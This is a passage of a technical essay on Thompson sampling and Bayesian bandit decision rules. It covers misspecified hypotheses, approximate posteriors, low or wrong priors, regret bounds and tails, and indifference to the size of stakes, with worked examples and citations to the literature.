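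Since the log odds don't drift off to infinity in either direction, their average daily change must be zero in the long run. If *f* is the share of days on the left path, then −0.28*f* + 0.55(1 − *f*) = 0, so *f* = 2/3. The walker takes the worse path on one day in three and loses about 33 successful trips per thousand days, however much data comes in. Yet the walker is confident on more than half of all days in the long run, with at least 94% certainty in L on 43% of days and at least 94% certainty in R on another 11%.

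Dai and colleagues simulated a similar case with normal rewards. The two actions have true means of −0.2 and −0.6, while one hypothesis predicts 1 and −1 and the other predicts −1 and 1. In 300 runs of 500 rounds, the weights on the hypotheses kept swinging and the average regret stayed positive. By the same calculation as for the walker, the agent takes the better action three quarters of the time and has an average regret of 0.1 per round.

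### What decides between settling and cycling

For each path *a*, let Δ_a be the average change in the log odds on L from one trip:

$$\Delta_a = D(\text{truth}_a \,\|\, R_a) - D(\text{truth}_a \,\|\, L_a),$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for that path. Δ_a is positive if L fits the results from that path better than R does. When the hypotheses favour different actions, the outcome depends on the signs of the two Δs. The following table keeps the walker's two hypotheses and changes only the truth.

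| True success rates (left, right) | Δ_left | Δ_right | Beliefs in the long run | Trips lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30% | −0.28 | +0.55 | Never settle | 0.033 |
| 70%, 60% | +0.55 | −0.28 | Settle on L (69%) or on R (31%) | 0 or 0.1 |
| 70%, 40% | +0.55 | +0.28 | Settle on L | 0 |

Dai and colleagues call these cases self-defeating, self-confirming and uniformly dominated. If both paths are good, each hypothesis fits the data from the path that would be best if it were true, and early luck decides which hypothesis the walker comes to trust. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, and a walker who starts with equal weights has a 31% chance of settling permanently on the worse path. The paper's main theorem correctly defines the chance of settling on L by an equation that depends partly on the starting weights. An appendix mistakenly gives this chance as −Δ_right/(Δ_left − Δ_right),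 which would be 1/3 here, but that formula gives the weight of L at which the two effects cancel.

A hypothesis that fits better for every action can still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one hypothesis gives the left and right paths success rates of 60% and 50%, another gives them 10% and 20%, and the true rates are 50% and 55%. The first is closer on both paths, so the walker comes to trust it and takes the left path forever, although the right one is better. The paper's summary for two actions lists zero regret under uniform dominance, but this holds only if the best action under the dominant hypothesis is also the best under the true rates.

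The self-defeating case has a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent can mix actions. In this equilibrium, L and R have equal weights, so both paths look equally good to the walker, and the walker goes left twice as often as right, so both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The walker's actual choices match this two-to-one ratio on average. But at equal weights, Thompson sampling takes each path half the time, so the weights soon move away again.

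The cycling can also happen without Thompson sampling. A walker using the one-step Bayesian rule takes the left path whenever L has more than half the weight, and the results then lower that weight. Dai and colleagues credit Yaw Nyarko with finding in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can cycle forever.

The number of hypotheses considered can matter more than the decision rule. Suppose the seller from before considers only *a* = 12 and *a* = 8, which make 6 and 4 the best prices. At a price of 6, customers buy 3 units, which is closer to the 2 predicted by *a* = 8 than to the 6 predicted by *a* = 12. At a price of 4, they buy 7 units, which is closer to the 8 predicted by *a* = 12 than to the 4 predicted by *a* = 8. Sales at each price therefore favor the hypothesis that recommends the other price. A seller using Thompson sampling charges each price half the time and earns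 23 per period on average, while always charging 4 would earn 28. The seller who could consider every value of *a* settled on a price of 5. Dai and colleagues find that when two hypotheses share the same wrong slope, the seller can cycle between prices only if they underestimate how strongly customers react to the price. A seller who overestimates it ends up with one price, which may be the worse of the two.

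For longer lists of hypotheses, known conditions guarantee settling or cycling in some cases, but they don't cover every case. All the hypotheses can keep their weight only if some mixture of their preferred actions leaves all the odds unchanged on average. If the average changes were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, such a mixture would exist with probability 2^(1−*m*) for *m* hypotheses, which is 1 in 512 for ten. Real hypotheses are not random in this way, but the figure suggests that most hypotheses in a long list usually lose their weight, though the remaining few may still cycle among themselves.

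### Simulations with the wrong reward curve

In an earlier paper also titled *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) simulated an agent that chooses a number, such as a price, and assumes that the reward is a quadratic function of it. In one version, the true reward curve is two straight lines that meet at a kink. In the other, it is quadratic except for a narrow band of actions where the reward drops by a fixed amount.

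With the band, the agent's most probable parameter values did not converge to a single point, and different runs could approach different values. This is partly because a quadratic has three parameters, so many different quadratics pass through the same point and data from one action can't distinguish them. Average regret levelled off at a constant instead of falling to zero, so total regret grew in proportion to time.

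Dai nevertheless calls the regret "relatively robust" compared with the correctly specified case. The evidence is thin. It consists of plots from 50 runs and a proof that average regret stays below some constant, which is true of any decision rule if the loss per round is bounded.

His other results concern the agent's beliefs. If some hypotheses fit the data worse whatever the agent does, their total weight shrinks exponentially on average. A hypothesis can end up with all the weight only if no rival better fits the data produced by the action that is best under that hypothesis. In the walker's self-defeating case, neither L nor R meets this condition.

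### A correct list with approximate weights

Thompson sampling can also fail when the true hypothesis is in the set, if the agent draws hypotheses with slightly wrong probabilities. Exact posteriors are often impractical to compute for complex models, so programs draw from an approximation. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that average regret may not go to zero even if the approximation always stays within a fixed error of the exact posterior, however small that error is.

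They measure error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The direction determines which mistakes count as small.

Suppose we measure the divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation. In the wolves example, the new path is better by 0.3 successful trips per day. An approximation might always move 1% of the new path's probability to the known path, even when the walker should be almost certain there are no wolves. The error is at most 0.01 nats, but the walker loses 3 successful trips per thousand days forever. In general, an error of ε can reduce the expected reward in every round by (1 − e^(−ε)) times the gap.

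Variational inference, a common method that fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, is designed to minimise the divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior. The resulting approximation can leave out unlikely hypotheses. At the start of the wolves example, when the truth has a weight of 0.1, an approximation that gives the wolves hypothesis all the weight has an error, measured by this divergence, of log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. The walker then gets stuck on the known path, as under the one-step rule, and the error never grows. If the truth had started with a weight of 0.01, an error of about 0.01 nats would have been enough to keep the walker there.

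Phan and colleagues propose adding random exploration for approximations that leave out too much. In round *t*, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with a probability such as 1/*t*, which goes to zero but has an infinite sum over all rounds. Otherwise it draws from the approximation. The random choices make the exact posterior concentrate on the best action. If the approximation kept giving a worse action some fixed probability *d* while its exact probability *q* went to zero, the error would include the term *d* log(*d*/*q*), which grows without limit. So if the error stays within any fixed bound, even a large one, the approximation must concentrate too.

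The remedy is slow. With a rate of 1/*t*, the walker makes fewer than four random trips on the new path in the first thousand days, and about seven in the first million. The theorem guarantees only that average regret goes to zero, not how fast. It also assumes that each action's reward distribution stays the same over time, which excludes rival hypotheses that predict wolves only on rare days. The remedy doesn't help if the approximation keeps moving 1% of the probability to the worse path, since that error stays small even when the exact posterior puts almost all its probability on the better one.

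Phan and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, using a prior that favoured the worse one. Over 100 rounds, average regret was higher than under exact Thompson sampling when the standard deviation of the draws was either 4.5 or 0.3 times the correct value. Adding random exploration reduced regret when the draws were too narrow, but not when they were too wide. It also improved results with variational inference and another practical approximation in a problem with fifty actions.

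But a constant error does not always cause lasting regret. Draws that are 4.5 times too wide have a constant error of about 2 nats, but they still narrow as data accumulate. The agent explores several times more than it needs to, yet its average regret can still go to zero, as with the wider draws that Halder and colleagues use to even out the shares of tied actions.

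## What a low prior on the truth costs

The convergence proofs require only that the true hypothesis starts with a weight above zero. A weight of one in ten thousand meets this condition as well as a weight of one half, but an agent that starts with the smaller weight can lose far more reward before it converges.

### Waiting for a trial

Suppose the action that would provide evidence for the true hypothesis is best only under that hypothesis. This is the case in the wolves example, where the new path succeeds 80% of the time but the walker gives most weight to the hypothesis that it succeeds 20% of the time. If the true hypothesis has weight *p*, the walker draws it with probability *p* each day, so the first trip on the new path comes on day 1/*p* on average. Each day on the known path before then means 0.3 fewer successful trips on average.

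| Results on the new path so far | Odds on the truth | Average wait for the next trip | Average loss while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10 days | 2.7 trips |
| One failure | 1 to 36 | 37 days | 10.8 trips |
| Two failures | 1 to 144 | 145 days | 43.2 trips |

With a prior of 0.0001 on the truth, the first trip comes after 10,000 days on average, and the walker loses about 3,000 successful trips by then.

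The expected wait in days is the inverse of the truth's weight. As shown earlier, the expected value of this inverse never changes in the wolves example, so the average wait for the second trip is also 10 days. After ten trips, 97% of walkers can expect to wait less than two days for the next one. The average over all walkers is still 10 days because a few unlucky ones will wait for months, years or even millennia. Every walker's total loss is finite with probability one, but the average loss keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days.

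How long Thompson sampling takes to try an action depends on the total weight of all the hypotheses under which that action is best, so a tiny prior on the true hypothesis can be harmless. Suppose a doctor has ten treatments and thinks each could have any of eleven cure rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. If all combinations are equally likely, the true one has a prior of about 1 in 26 billion. But each treatment is equally likely to be the best, so the doctor starts by trying each with a probability of 10%.

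### Regret averaged over the prior

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved a bound that holds for every prior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses among *K* actions for *T* rounds, its regret averaged over the prior is at most

$$14\sqrt{KT}.$$

With two actions, this bound is about 1,980 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.2 per round. After a million rounds, it is about 0.02 per round. For some priors, no rule can get the average below √(KT)/20, so a better bound could improve only the constant.

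The proof gives each action a score that depends only on the data so far. Because of probability matching, the chosen action and the best one have the same expected score. The expected loss in a round is therefore the sum of two expected differences. The first is the best action's true mean reward minus its score, and the second is the chosen action's score minus its true mean reward. Bubeck and Liu use an action's average observed reward plus a bonus as the score, as in UCB. Over *T* rounds, the first difference adds up to at most 6√(KT) and the second to at most 7.6√(KT).

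Such an average can hide large losses under an unlikely hypothesis. If there are no wolves, but a walker gives that hypothesis a prior of 0.0001, the walker loses on average at least 285 of a possible 300 successful trips over 1,000 days. This loss adds only about 0.03 to the average over the prior. To get a bound for this one case from the average, we have to divide by the prior. For 10,000 days, the resulting bound is nearly 20 million trips, although the walker cannot lose more than one trip per day.

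### Regret when an unlikely hypothesis is true

Liu and Li worked out how regret depends on the prior when there are two actions and two hypotheses. If the truth has a small prior *p*, regret after *T* rounds is of order √(T/p) under the success rates that cause the most regret for that *p* and *T*. If *p* is close to one, this worst-case regret is of order √((1−p)T).

A rough calculation explains the first rate. At weight *p*, the agent takes the informative action in a fraction *p* of rounds. If the gap is Δ, each trial provides evidence of order Δ², so the agent needs about 1/(pΔ²) rounds to find the truth, at a cost of Δ per round. The total is 1/(pΔ), but it can't exceed ΔT, the cost of being wrong in every round. The loss is greatest when these two limits are equal, at Δ = 1/√(pT), and it is then √(T/p). For 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, this gives:

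| Prior weight of the truth | Hardest gap | Order of the worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 141 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the figure equals the number of rounds, so the agent may lose a fixed fraction of the total available reward.

The matching lower bound comes from a problem much like the wolves example. One action succeeds half the time under both hypotheses, and the other succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ under the truth and 1/2 − Δ under the rival. Liu and Li set Δ to 1/√(8pT) and prove that regret is at least 0.0042√(T/p) if *p* is at most one half and *T* is at least 1/*p*. The actual regret is much higher. For *p* = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 4.2. Δ is 0.035, so the agent can lose at most 354, and approximating the odds by a continuous random process gives an average loss of about 300.

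The worst case for the second rate is an overly optimistic rival hypothesis, where regret is at least 0.07√((1−p)T) if *T* is at least 1/(1 − p).

The proof of the upper bound for small *p* follows the truth's weight from *p* until it either rises to 1.5*p* or falls to some lower level *B*. Because the expected inverse weight never changes, the weight reaches *B* first with probability at most *B*/*p*. The agent then loses at most ΔT, which adds at most BΔT/p to the expected loss. Until the weight reaches either level, it stays above *B*, so evidence for the truth accumulates at a rate of at least order BΔ² per round. This stage therefore lasts about 1/(BΔ²) rounds, during which the agent loses about 1/(BΔ). With the best choice of *B*, both losses are about √(T/p). If the weight rises to 1.5*p*, a new stage begins there with a smaller expected loss, and the total over all stages is still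 a constant multiple of √(T/p).

The constant in the upper bound is too large for practical use. For the walker's original prior of 0.1 and 10,000 days, the bound is about 1.9 million successful trips. The bound also assumes that no single result can change the odds by more than a fixed factor, which excludes treatments that always fail. The lower bounds extend to two actions and any countable list of hypotheses, in the sense that some of these problems are this hard. But for more than two hypotheses, Liu and Li only prove an upper bound of order √T/*p* for small *p*, which is 10,000 instead of 1,000 in the table's middle row. They conjecture that √(T/*p*) is the correct order in this case too.

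These rates also describe regret at the worst gap for each *T*. In a single problem the gap is fixed, at 0.3 for the walker, and expected regret grows only like log *T*. A small prior still makes that regret much larger, because the walker has to wait longer for each early trip.

A strong prior therefore lowers worst-case regret if it favours the true hypothesis and raises it if it doesn't. Suppose an agent gives one hypothesis a weight of 0.99 and the other 0.01, and plays for *T* = 10,000 rounds. Worst-case regret is of order 10 if the favoured hypothesis is true and 1,000 if the other is. With equal weights, it is of order 100 either way. By these rates, the product of the two regrets is always about *T*, so making one ten times smaller makes the other ten times larger.

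Other algorithms may face the same trade-off. Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, an algorithm that weights the advice of several experts by their past performance. If each hypothesis is treated as an expert, EXP4's regret bounds depend on the prior in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm has better worst-case bounds for two actions and two hypotheses.

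### Why prediction is cheaper

A low prior costs much less if the agent only has to predict. Suppose a forecaster uses Bayes' rule to average the hypotheses' predictions, and pays −log *q* after giving probability *q* to what then happens. The average gives any sequence of results at least *p* times the probability that the truth gives it. The forecaster's total penalty therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most

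$$\log\frac{1}{p},$$

however long the forecasting goes on. For a prior of 0.0001, that is 9.2.

The forecaster sees every result whatever it predicts, but the walker sees only the results of the path it chooses. Suppose a neighbour takes the new path every day and reports what happened. On average, each report adds 0.83 to the log odds on the truth, so a walker with a prior of 0.0001 reaches even odds in about 11 days. Without the neighbour, the walker takes 10,000 days on average just to try the new path once.

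A low prior on the truth can also do little harm to an agent that acts, if every action is informative. Suppose the walker knows that one path succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. A walker who is nearly sure of the wrong answer takes the worse path and expects 80% of trips to succeed, but only half do. Each day's trip adds 0.22 on average to the log odds on the truth, so a walker who starts with a prior of 0.0001 on the truth takes only about 41 days to reach even odds.

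Bubeck and Liu analysed a similar problem with equal priors, where the agent knows the mean rewards of both actions but not which action has which. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by Δ, they proved that expected regret is at most Δ + 578/Δ, however long the agent continues. They did not try to make the constant 578 as small as possible. Expected regret in the wolves example has no fixed limit, because an unlucky walker can be stuck on the known path for a very long time.

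### Priors that are wrong

In many applications, the agent faces a series of similar problems, and its prior is supposed to describe how often each kind of problem occurs. For example, a news website recommends articles to new users whose tastes vary. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied what happens if the website's prior doesn't match the real distribution of tastes. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the wrong prior changes Thompson sampling's expected total reward over *T* rounds by at most

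$$2T^2\varepsilon.$$

To prove this, Simchowitz and colleagues imagine two agents, one with each prior, that face the same user and share random numbers as far as possible. The probability that they ever behave differently is at most 2Tε, and if they do, their rewards differ by at most *T*, so the expected difference is at most 2T²ε. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.2 over 10 rounds and 20 over 100 rounds. From 500 rounds on, it is at least *T*, the largest possible total reward, so it is useful only for short series of decisions.

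They also construct priors for which the loss is close to T²ε/2, so the loss can actually grow as *T*². These cases need many more actions than rounds and an ε far smaller than 1/*T*. The result is consistent with the bound of 14√(KT), because that bound exceeds *T* when there are more actions than rounds. It also helps explain why eventual convergence is of little use to a website that gets only a few chances before a user leaves.

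This is also a bound on an average. Suppose one user in a thousand wants something to which the website's prior gives zero probability. The prior may be off by only 0.001, and average reward barely falls, but the website will never learn what that user wants.

The width of the prior can matter more than where it is centred. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a normal prior with variance 1/*m* counts as much as *m* observations. Suppose two actions have mean rewards of 0.1 and 0, but the agent expects 0 from the better one and 0.5 from the worse one, and each prior counts as much as 10,000 observations. After 10,000 rounds on the worse action, the agent still rates it 0.25 higher, which is about 20 times the standard deviation of the difference between the values it samples for the two actions. It will almost certainly not have tried the better action by then. Fan and Glynn (2021),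 in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling*, warn that performance can be catastrophically poor when the prior is this narrow and its means are wrong.

They also prove that, for gaps that shrink like 1/√*T*, the choice of a fixed prior stops mattering as *T* grows, provided it has positive density around the true mean rewards. The simulations in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) fit this result. Changing a normal prior's mean, or its standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, made almost no difference to regret. But *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that standard regret bounds for a fixed problem assume such diffuse priors, which make the agent explore every action enough. If the prior gives the best action too low a probability of being best, regret per round may never go to zero.

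A small error in the prior or in the assumed noise can also build up across many unknown quantities. In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) study rewards that are a weighted sum of an action's features, with *d* unknown weights. They construct problems in which the agent keeps making serious mistakes for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with *d*. In one version, the data are *less* noisy than the agent assumes.

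In that version, the agent first sees one result for each feature. The features come in pairs, and the agent then retests one from each pair, tending to pick those with good results. Because it expects noise, it treats the first results partly as luck and sets its estimates too close to zero. A second good result then moves the estimate up, which leaves an average upward bias of about 0.05 per pair. The agent then repeatedly chooses between doing nothing and an action that is good if the features' weights are low. The biases from all the pairs add up against this action, while the random errors in each draw mostly cancel out. With 2,500 pairs, the agent's estimates rate the action as worse than doing nothing by about three standard deviations of the draw, on average, although it may be better. Doing nothing provides no evidence, so the agent has to wait for a very unusual draw, as the walker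 does with a very low prior.

Making the draws about √*d* times as wide prevents this, but it also makes the best known regret bound √*d* times as large, or 10 times as large for a hundred weights. Hamidi and Bayati prove that much less widening is enough if the best actions are sufficiently varied.

### Rare runs of bad luck

Even with a reasonable prior, early bad luck can leave the best action with a very low weight. In the original wolves example, the average wait for the next trip reaches 145 days with probability 1/16 and 2,305 days with probability 1/256. The probability of waiting at least *x* days is roughly proportional to 1/*x*.

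Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that this pattern is common among algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that expected regret must grow at least in proportion to log *T*, and found the smallest possible constant. For several standard families of rewards, Thompson sampling achieves it. If rewards are normally distributed, any algorithm that does so has

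$$P(\text{regret} > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for values of *x* ranging from a small power of *T* up to a fixed fraction of *T*. The approximation is in terms of logarithms, so it determines how fast the probability falls but not the constant in front.

For two actions with a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the long-run formula gives a typical regret of about 37 after 10,000 rounds. The probability of a regret above 1,000 is very roughly one in a thousand. When the probability of a regret above *x* falls like 1/*x*, regrets between 100 and 1,000 contribute as much to the average as regrets between 1,000 and 10,000. The average squared regret grows at least almost in proportion to *T*, although the square of the typical regret grows only like (log *T*)².

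These disasters happen when the best action does badly in its first few trials. An agent with optimal expected regret tries an action that looks inferior only about log *T* times in *T* rounds, so about log *T* unlucky results are enough to keep it away from the best action for nearly the whole period. The probability of that many unlucky results shrinks only as a power of *T*. To look best for that long, an inferior action would need a number of lucky results proportional to *T*, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially in *T*. Fan and Glynn confirm that when regret is very large, the inferior actions' average rewards are close to their true values.

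Large losses can be rarer when each result is either a success or a failure. For treatments that cure 80% and 70% of patients, the lower bound on the probability of losing more than *x* falls like 1/*x*^1.34, so the bound is about 22 times smaller for a loss ten times as large. As the two cure rates get closer, the exponent approaches 1. Fan and Glynn prove that these exponents are exact for KL-UCB, a version of UCB with the lowest possible expected regret, but for Thompson sampling they prove only the lower bound. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the analysis of a related UCB algorithm to much broader classes of rewards. They point out that a clinical trial with a large loss could give many patients an inferior treatment.

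### What more exploration buys

The simplest protection against a low prior is to raise it. Over 10,000 rounds, raising the prior of an unlikely hypothesis from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the worst-case regret from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,000 if that hypothesis is true. If its rival is true, the worst-case regret rises from the order of 1 to the order of 10. This is worthwhile for someone who fears one very large loss, but not for someone who is right to be confident and makes the decision many times.

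The agent can also draw several hypotheses and take the action with the highest reward under any of them. Simchowitz and colleagues include this rule in their analysis. With five draws, the walker in the wolves example takes the new path on the first day with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, and the average wait falls from 10 days to 2.4. But the agent also gives overly optimistic hypotheses more influence and can be up to five times as sensitive to errors in the prior.

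Random exploration limits how long the walker waits to try the new path. If the walker tosses a coin between the paths on 1% of days, the average wait is at most 200 days, however little weight the true hypothesis has. But the walker then loses about 1.5 successful trips per thousand days forever.

A walker can lose much less by starting with a fixed trial. Suppose a walker whose prior probability that there are no wolves is 0.0001 first takes the new path 20 times, whatever happens. If there are no wolves, that hypothesis ends up with more than half the weight 91% of the time. If there are wolves, the walker loses 6 successful trips on average. Without the trial, a walker would lose about 3,000 successful trips waiting to first take the new path if there were no wolves. The loss from the trial is this small only because the walker loses just one day when a trip fails.

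Fan and Glynn calculate how much expected regret rises when KL-UCB explores more to guard against rare bad luck. Increasing exploration by a factor of 1 + *b* multiplies expected regret by the same factor and makes the probability of losing more than *x* fall at least as fast as 1/*x*^(1+b). Doubling exploration raises expected regret in the example with a gap of 0.5 from about 37 to about 74, and lowers the probability of losing more than 1,000 from very roughly one in a thousand to one in a million. The extra exploration also gives some protection if rewards are noisier than the designer assumed or if bad results tend to cluster.

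*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) goes further and gives a policy whose probability of losing more than *x* shrinks exponentially in *x*/√(KT), up to constants and smaller factors. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve this if its expected regret grows more slowly than every power of *T* in each fixed problem. This rules out Thompson sampling, whose expected regret grows like log *T*. An agent with this protection must accept expected regret that grows like a power of *T* in at least some problems where Thompson sampling would do much better on average.

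## Choosing without regard to the size of the stakes

Under Thompson sampling, the weight of a hypothesis determines how often the agent acts on it. The size of the rewards doesn't affect the current choice, as long as the best action under each hypothesis stays the same. The agent takes that action with the same probability whether it is barely better than the next best or a thousand times better.

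### A lock with a million codes

A reader's comment on *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* illustrates this with a suitcase that has a six-digit lock. In each round, the agent can enter a code or pass. It gets a reward of 10 for the correct code, 1 for a wrong one, and 9 for passing. With a million equally likely codes, the expected reward of a guess is 1 + 9/1,000,000 = 1.000009, so passing is far better for the current round.

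Thompson sampling never passes while it is searching for the code, and there is no reason to pass once it has found it. Under each hypothesis, one particular code is correct and the best action is to enter it. Passing is second best under all million hypotheses. The commenter calls the rule too perfectionistic because it picks an action that is optimal in some world over one that is great in all of them. The plurality rule has the same fault.

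The one advantage of guessing is that each wrong guess rules out a code. Compared with someone who knew the code, an agent that always passes loses 1 per round. An agent that guesses until it finds the code loses 9 per wrong guess, or about 4.5 million in total on average. A Bayes-optimal planner therefore guesses if it has more than about 4.5 million rounds, and otherwise always passes. Thompson sampling guesses even with only one round left.

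The commenter removes this complication by supposing that an agent that passes may still try a code and learn whether it is correct, but gets 9 either way. Passing now provides as much information as guessing, so the planner passes until it knows the code, however many rounds there are. It loses about 500,000 on average, while Thompson sampling still guesses and loses about 4.5 million.

### One safe arm among a hundred

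The bandits from Leike and colleagues have the same structure. A known arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, and among a hundred other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With ε = 0.01 and a hundred rounds, the planner's regret was 1 and Thompson sampling's was about 50. If ε were one millionth, the planner's regret would be only 0.0001, but Thompson sampling would still incur a regret of about 50 to find an arm that is better by one millionth.

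Here too, searching is worthwhile if the agent has enough rounds. With ε = 0.01, the planner would also search if it had more than 4,950. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, searching is never worthwhile. Its value is 0.634 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the planner stays with the known arm as long as that arm yields more.

Russo and colleagues describe a gambler at a slot machine who will leave when friends arrive. If the gambler expects to play fewer rounds than there are arms, settling for a good arm early is better than continuing to try new ones.

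### Pascal's mugging

Garrabrant regards this indifference to the size of rewards as an advantage because it gives some protection against Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make up for its low probability.

Suppose the stranger asks for $5 and promises a trillion dollars, and the agent gives this promise a weight of one in a billion. The expected gain from paying is about $1,000 − $5 = $995, so an agent that follows the one-step Bayesian rule pays. An agent that follows the plurality rule refuses, and one that uses Thompson sampling pays with probability one in a billion. If the stranger raises the offer to a quadrillion dollars, this probability doesn't change unless the larger promise also changes the weight.

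Garrabrant makes this point about the plurality rule, but it also applies to Thompson sampling because both rules use only the weights. The stranger can still gain influence by making the promise more believable, or by telling many stories that together have substantial weight.

Ignoring the size of the stakes in this way is harmful when the stakes are large. Suppose a shopkeeper has stock worth $300,000 and can insure it for a year for $500. The shopkeeper gives weight 0.01 to the hypothesis that the shop's wiring is faulty and will start a fire that destroys the stock this year, and weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that the wiring is sound and there will be no fire. The expected loss without insurance is $3,000, so a shopkeeper following the one-step rule buys insurance. Under Thompson sampling, the shopkeeper buys it with probability 0.01, and the expected cost for the year is $2,975 instead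 of $500.

### Uncertainty between hypotheses and within them

The result would be different if the shopkeeper had a single hypothesis, under which the wiring has a 1% chance of starting a fire this year. Buying insurance is the best action under that hypothesis, so a shopkeeper using Thompson sampling would always buy it. The overall probability of a fire is the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the shopkeeper places the uncertainty between two hypotheses or within one, as when the doctor merged H1 and H2 in the first example.

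The commenter makes the same point about the lock. If the code is a random event within a single hypothesis, an agent following any of Garrabrant's three rules passes until something reveals the code.

Merging hypotheses can also prevent the agent from learning. A walker who merges the two hypotheses about wolves never leaves the known path, just as under the one-step rule. In the lock without the stipulation, an agent that merges all the codes passes in every round, even if there are ten million rounds.

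Splitting hypotheses too finely causes a different problem. Any random hypothesis can be split into deterministic ones, each of which fixes the result of every action in every round. This doesn't affect the one-step rule, but drawing a deterministic hypothesis amounts to drawing an imaginary result for the next patient. Russo and colleagues warn against this misreading of Thompson sampling, which can keep an agent choosing worse actions forever. The convergence proofs don't rule this out, because they require the true hypothesis to have a positive prior, and here each complete sequence of random results has a prior of zero.

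Garrabrant describes the choice as where to draw the boundary between ordinary averaging of rewards, which the agent uses within a cluster, and geometric averaging, which it uses across clusters. One big cluster gives the one-step rule, while clusters that are too small may leave the agent hardly maximising anything. He thinks the right boundary depends on the context and gives no general rule for finding it. A shopkeeper could put all the ordinary risks in one cluster and the stranger's promise in another, but would first have to decide which risks are ordinary.

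### Bargaining between hypotheses

Garrabrant replied to the commenter that Thompson sampling combines two steps, and that an agent could use either one alone. One is to find the best action under each hypothesis, and the plurality rule uses only this step. The other is to average geometrically across hypotheses. Using only that step gives something like Nash bargaining, in which several parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over some baseline. Here each hypothesis is a party, and its gain is the agent's expected reward under it minus the baseline. With weights w_h, expected rewards u_h and baselines d_h, the agent maximises

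$$\sum_h w_h \log(u_h - d_h).$$

Multiplying all the rewards and the baseline under one hypothesis by a thousand only adds a constant to this sum, so larger rewards alone don't give a hypothesis more influence. The rule still accounts for how close an action comes to the best one under each hypothesis, and in the lock example it passes.

Garrabrant objects that the result depends on the baselines. He likes Thompson sampling partly because choosing a best action under each hypothesis turns everything into probabilities, which have a natural zero. In the wolves example, the walker never takes the new path if the baseline is zero successful trips. If the baseline is instead the worst available action under each hypothesis, the walker takes the new path with probability 0.1, as under Thompson sampling. With this baseline, the two rules always agree if there are only two actions and neither hypothesis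 rates them equally.

But an option that nobody would choose can then change the decision. Suppose there is also a swamp, worth −100 under the wolves hypothesis and 0.5 under the true one. Compared with the swamp, both paths look almost equally good under the wolves hypothesis. The walker now always takes the new path, although neither path has changed.

Bargaining also lacks the long-run guarantee that Garrabrant mentions in favour of Thompson sampling. In the lock example without the stipulation, the bargaining agent never learns the code, and in the medical example it always gives treatment C, which provides no information.

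### Settling for good enough

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) keeps the random draw but changes the action it leads to. In satisficing Thompson sampling, the agent aims for an action that is close enough to the best one and easier to identify. In one version, the agent goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose reward is within some tolerance of the best under the drawn hypothesis.

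If passing comes first in the order and the tolerance is 1, the agent always passes in the lock. It still refuses to pay the stranger unless it draws the hypothesis that the promise is true, because refusing is best under the ordinary hypotheses.

Satisficing can greatly reduce regret when there are many actions. Russo and Van Roy consider an unlimited number of arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling never uses the same arm twice, because there is always a better one it hasn't tried. With a discount factor of α, its expected discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − α)), while satisficing can keep it to at most 1/√(1 − α). For α = 0.9999, these values are 5,000 and 100.

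The tolerance only limits how much the agent may give up under the drawn hypothesis, and it does not make the agent compare stakes across hypotheses. If the shopkeeper's tolerance is $500 and insurance comes first in the order, the shopkeeper always buys it, because it costs $500 more than the best action under the hypothesis that the wiring is sound. If the premium rises to $501, the shopkeeper buys insurance only one time in a hundred, although the expected loss from a fire is still $3,000.

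### Paying for information

Another alternative, information-directed sampling, weighs the expected loss from an action against what the agent will learn from it. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, define it as the rule that chooses the action probabilities π that minimise

$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}.$$

Δ(π) is the expected regret in the current round. The information gain, g(π), is the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best, so it excludes information that doesn't help identify that action. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals log 100, or about 4.6 nats, when a hundred actions are equally likely to be best.

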